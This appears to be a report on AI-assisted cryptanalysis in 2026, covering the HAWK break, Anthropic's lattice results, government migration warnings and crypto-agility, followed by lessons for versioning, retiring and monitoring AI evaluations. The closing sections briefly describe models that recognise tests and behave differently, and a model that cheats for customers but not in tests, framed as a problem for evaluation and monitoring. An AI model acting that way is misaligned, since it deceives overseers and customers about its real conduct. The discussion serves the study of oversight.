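Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and posted it to NIST's public mailing list on 28 July, so the designers had at least four weeks to study it before the post. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, another cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of the post, and the designers withdrew HAWK after about 17 hours. Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's security but made it uncompetitive with the other candidates.

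In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. He admits that the team pushed efficiency "one step too far". Van Gent thinks his own work was missing only a modest step. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week, although knowing that an attack existed may have helped.

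In the same announcement, Anthropic described an improved attack on a weakened form of AES-128 with seven rounds instead of ten. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack but still impractical, since the attacker must obtain the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The attack does not work on the full cipher, so AES can still serve as the reference for NIST's security categories.

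The AES result took much longer to check than the HAWK attack. The model spent a week developing the idea, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. Anyone could run the HAWK program, but nobody can run the complete attack on seven-round AES. Anthropic expects that people checking results will soon struggle to keep up with the models producing them.

### Faster attacks on new designs

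China has its own programme, NGCC, for choosing new cryptographic algorithms. In *NGCC Round 1*, Ivezic (2026) counted 104 public findings in the three days after the candidates appeared in September. An AI-assisted search found bugs in the candidates' software on the first day, and other researchers broke five of the designs on the second. In 2017, researchers posted attacks on four candidates in the first ten days of NIST's first round.

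This comparison is rough, because the Chinese candidates may have been weaker, and a software bug is not a break of the underlying algorithm. But other evidence suggests that AI has made it easier to find attacks. The Hacker News describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks released in July. Five models each broke 65% to 86% of the schemes in its easier group and six to 12 full-strength schemes in a harder one.

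If attacks have become easier to find, older records of surviving them are harder to interpret. Bernstein's model of the competition measured an algorithm's record in months, but two years of human attention up to 2022 may have involved less scrutiny than a few weeks of determined attacks by AI models. HAWK's two rounds of expert review were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed in May 2026.

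### The lattice result of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. One of them, on the structured lattices behind NIST's main standards, proves that a quantum computer could solve certain structured-lattice problems far faster than anyone had known, if the structure is large enough. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic also released versions of its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check would have caught an invalid step like the one in Chen's argument.

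Earlier practical attacks essentially ignored the extra regularity of structured lattices and treated them like any other lattice, as Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains. The new attack exploits that regularity. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time, leaving out less important factors, as

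*n*^(poly(*k*) × log *n*),

where *n* is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, *k* is the rank (roughly, how many polynomials the private key contains) and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry.

For a fixed *k*, this grows more slowly than any exponential but faster than any polynomial. An example with invented constants shows how such an attack can be important in theory but useless in practice. Suppose the old attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and the new one takes *n*^(16 log₂ *n*), which equals 2^(16 × (log₂ *n*)²).

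| *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³¹³⁶ |

The new attack wins eventually, but only at sizes where both attacks are hopeless. At 256 it is vastly slower.

The real standards also use *n* = 256. According to CIRG, breaking their smallest versions with the new attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. Estimates for the best attacks on Kyber-512 range from about 2¹³⁷ to 2¹⁵¹ gates on ordinary computers, excluding memory use, whose effect on the total is disputed. CIRG calls the new attack "galactic", a term for algorithms that are faster than the alternatives only at impractically large sizes.

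ML-KEM and ML-DSA also benefit from keeping *n* at 256 and increasing *k* in their stronger versions, because the attack's advantage appears when *n* grows. Since *k* is in the exponent, the attack still takes much more computation against a stronger version.

Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on widely used lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers. The running time of these attacks grows slightly more slowly than an exponential. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

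Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the mathematics of ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run, though it still ranks them among the strongest public-key algorithms available. Anthropic tested the attack and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat. CIRG is more cautious. It thinks researchers will probably improve the attack soon, and leaves open whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. CIRG's position seems safer, because outsiders had only had the drafts for two weeks and cryptanalysts have often improved an attack after seeing the first version.

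Falcon uses the same family of structured lattices, so better versions of the attack could affect all three of NIST's lattice selections. The backups, HQC and the hash-based SPHINCS+, rely on different mathematics.

### What users were told to do

Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, advised organisations that already used the lattice standards to do nothing for the moment. Replacing keys or algorithms in a hurry can lead to mistakes that expose data, and this was a greater danger than the new attack. NIST had not commented by 1 December. Ryan expected experts to need weeks or months to work out what the result meant for the standards.

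CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It advised people to choose the highest security level their application could support. It also wanted NIST and other bodies to standardise more algorithms with different designs, even if they were less efficient. NIST had made the opposite choice when it dropped the slower FrodoKEM in 2022.

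CIRG asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Failed attacks are the evidence for trusting an algorithm, but researchers usually have less reason to publish them than successful ones. If a company discloses only its successes, outsiders cannot tell whether a system with no published attack has resisted a serious attempt or never faced one.

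CIRG issued its assessment on the day the papers appeared, which helped to correct some rumours. Anthropic had shared drafts with cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, and people spent the next two weeks speculating about what it had found, with some falsely claiming on social media that RSA had been broken. Sharing the drafts privately gave experts time to study them, but it also meant that rumours spread among the public while nobody could check them.

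### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA (2026) told operators and suppliers of US national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. It referred to discoveries by AI companies "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", as well as the older concern about quantum computers. In a calmer joint statement, quoted by Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the NSA and two other government cybersecurity offices said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

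Because this warning came two days after the lattice papers, readers could easily connect the two. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement that distinguished them. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

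The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid". The centre's technical chief saw no immediate threat.

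Outsiders could run the attacks on HAWK and SIKE themselves, but in this case they have to rely on two companies and the governments those companies informed. Two separate discoveries and confirmation by a British agency make an error less likely, but outsiders still cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are or how quickly others might find them. Publishing the details would give attackers the same information before most users had migrated.

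The recommended response is easier to assess than the threat. Governments already wanted everyone to migrate because of quantum computers, so an organisation that moves faster because of the warning is mainly doing work sooner that it would have to do anyway. The risk is moving too fast. In 2024, Mattsson worried that deadlines would push companies into using immature software.

Those deadlines have become much tighter. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to them in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Google's internal deadline is 2029. A 2026 executive order moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030.

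### Whether NIST standardised lattices too early

The events of late 2026 support two opposite judgements of NIST's decision to fix standards before researchers fully understood them. One is that NIST was right. If it had waited for the theory of structured lattices to settle, users would have had no approved replacement for key exchange when the warnings of December 2026 came. Instead, ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites.

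The other judgement is that NIST relied too heavily on a kind of mathematics whose foundations were still uncertain. It accepted structured lattices because they were fast and had resisted known attacks. The November result shows that their structure can help a quantum attacker, at least at very large sizes. NIST's backup for key exchange, HQC, was also years behind ML-KEM.

The evidence so far favours the first judgement. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a large quantum computer could break a common elliptic curve in minutes. The new lattice attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. An organisation that stayed with elliptic curves because it doubted lattices would have chosen the option that is far easier to break with known quantum attacks. A large enough improvement to the lattice attack would reverse that comparison and make NIST's decision to standardise only one main KEM in 2024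 look much worse.

NIST has promised to review ML-KEM early if someone finds a mathematical weakness in it. It now has to decide whether an attack that is currently useless at the size the standard actually uses counts as such a weakness.

### Crypto-agility and hybrids

NIST's white paper CSWP 39, *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025), explains how to prepare for a standard's failure. Crypto-agility is the ability to replace and adapt cryptographic algorithms in software, hardware and networks while keeping systems secure and running. Organisations must know where they use each algorithm, their programs must be able to change algorithms without a complete rewrite, and the computers at both ends of a connection must agree on which one to use. Organisations often don't meet these requirements.

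In TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, a browser sends a list of the algorithms it supports, and the server picks one. Adding a new algorithm means giving it an identifier and updating the software at each end. An attacker might try to remove the strong algorithms from the list to make the server pick a weak one, so the browser and server later check that they saw the same messages. They also have to stop accepting broken algorithms eventually, or an attacker can keep trying to steer them towards one.

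Hardware also limits agility. Together, the public key and ciphertext of the smallest version of HQC are more than four times as large as those of the smallest ML-KEM. A sensor with enough memory for ML-KEM might not have enough for HQC, its backup. The NSA therefore tells operators to make sure systems have enough processing power and memory for future algorithms.

The hardest cases are keys built into a chip to check the signature on the first software a device loads. If an attacker can forge that signature, the owner may have to replace the chip, which is why the NSA gives these keys priority.

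Replacing a broken algorithm, however quickly, does not protect data that an adversary has already recorded. A hybrid key exchange can protect that data because the computers use a hash function to combine the secrets from two key exchanges, and an attacker who is missing either secret cannot compute the final key.

How much this helps depends on the second algorithm:

| What fails | ML-KEM with an elliptic curve | ML-KEM with HQC |
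|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM, to an ordinary computer | Data stay safe until someone has a large quantum computer | HQC protects the data |
| ML-KEM, to a quantum computer | The same machine could probably break the elliptic curve too | HQC protects the data |
| The other algorithm | ML-KEM protects the data | ML-KEM protects the data |

Today's web connections typically use a hybrid that includes an elliptic curve. This hybrid would give little protection against an improved version of the November attack, because that attack needs a quantum computer, which could also break the elliptic curve. CIRG encourages hybrids whose parts depend on different mathematical foundations. These hybrids need more data and computation, and programmers have to implement two complicated algorithms correctly.

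Switching signature algorithms before an attack is found is often enough, because a later attack does not undermine a signature that someone has already checked. This does not hold for signatures that people must still trust decades later, such as those on contracts or a device's built-in software.

### Revising an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation also needs a way to change when someone discovers that it is misleading. A version number on every reported score would serve the same purpose as an algorithm's identifier. The number has to cover the questions, the harness and the scoring script, because changing any of them can change the score, as Epoch AI's changes to its SWE-bench Verified harness show.

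Different version numbers show that two scores may not be comparable, but testers can estimate how the scores relate by running both versions on the same models. If five older models average 70% on the old version and 62% on the new one, the new version is about 8 points harder for those models. A newer model that scores 75% on the new version would probably have scored higher on the old one, but not necessarily 83%, because the gap may be smaller or larger for stronger models.

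For this comparison, testers need models that do not change. Open-weight models are convenient because anyone can store a copy and run it again years later, whereas a company can update or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers.

Replacing an evaluation can change the policy, not just the measurement, a problem that does not arise when replacing a cipher. ML-KEM and HQC do the same job, and both have to meet NIST's security definitions. A new test of "harmlessness" may define the term differently from the old one, so a model could pass one test and fail the other even if neither test is faulty.

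### Retiring an AI evaluation

NIST usually retires an algorithm in stages. It first deprecates the algorithm, meaning people may still use it but accept some risk, and later disallows it. The process can be very slow. Researchers seriously weakened the hash function SHA-1 in 2005, and NIST set a deadline of the end of 2030 for phasing it out completely.

An evaluation standard could use similar stages. A test with known faults might no longer count in decisions about releasing a model, but researchers could still use it to look for particular problems. The standard would have to state what moves a test from one stage to the next.

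Testers could examine 100 randomly chosen questions from a benchmark and retire it if more than ten have serious faults. Under this rule, they would have had about a 97% chance of retiring SWE-bench Verified, where at least 82 of the 500 problems were faulty. For a benchmark of the same size with only 25 faulty questions, the chance would be less than 1%. The limit of ten is arbitrary, but if a committee chooses it before anyone sees the results, a developer cannot argue for a different limit just because its model did well.

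Testers using such a rule would detect faulty questions more easily than contamination or evaluation awareness. An expert can read a question and see that its answer key is wrong. Testers also have to study the model to find out whether it has trained on the question or behaves differently because it recognises the test. They would need a separate rule for these problems and may have to retire a test for some models while keeping it for others.

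After an invalid test is retired, somebody also has to decide whether to retest the models that companies released because of its results. If only the scoring was wrong, testers with complete records can rescore the old answers, but if the questions had leaked, they have to run the models again on new ones. The HAWK team could withdraw its algorithm before anyone depended on it, but a developer may have millions of users by the time testers find the fault in the test.

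### NIST's proof and continuous monitoring

In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it said supports a "continuous-monitor-and-update" security model for AI systems. The proof extends the reasoning of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems to AI.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent set of axioms that can express ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs can be checked mechanically. Gödel showed how to construct a true statement about numbers that these axioms cannot prove. Adding that statement as an axiom does not make the set complete, because the larger set has an unprovable true statement of its own.

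If reasoning like Gödel's applies to AI security, any fixed set of safeguards leaves a gap, and closing that gap produces a new set with another one. Security would then depend on people who keep finding and repairing gaps, which is the model NIST supports. Cryptographers work in a similar way, though for a different reason. They haven't proved that every cipher must fail, but they haven't proved that ML-KEM is secure either, so they keep attacking it.

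An incompleteness argument shows that a gap exists, but not how often anyone will run into it or how much work an attacker must do to find it. A safeguard that fails on one extremely long input is incomplete in Gödel's sense but may still be good enough. To learn whether it is, testers need estimates of the work an attack requires, like those cryptographers use. A theorem about a formal model of an AI system applies to a real system only as far as the model describes that system correctly.

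The proof is therefore a reason not to treat a pass as permanent, but it does not show how often to retest. An evaluation standard could require a new test when a developer changes the model, when someone reports a serious flaw in the test, or after a fixed period. Each of these rules would miss some problems. With yearly tests, a developer could release several new models before the next test, while retesting after every small change could cost more than it is worth.

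Monitoring models in use can also reveal problems that tests miss. If a model often cheats when working for customers but rarely does so in a test, the difference suggests that the test is unrepresentative or that the model detects that it is being tested. Developers have most of the records needed for this comparison, and customers may not want outsiders to read them. Monitoring is much harder for open-weight models, because people can run them on their own computers.
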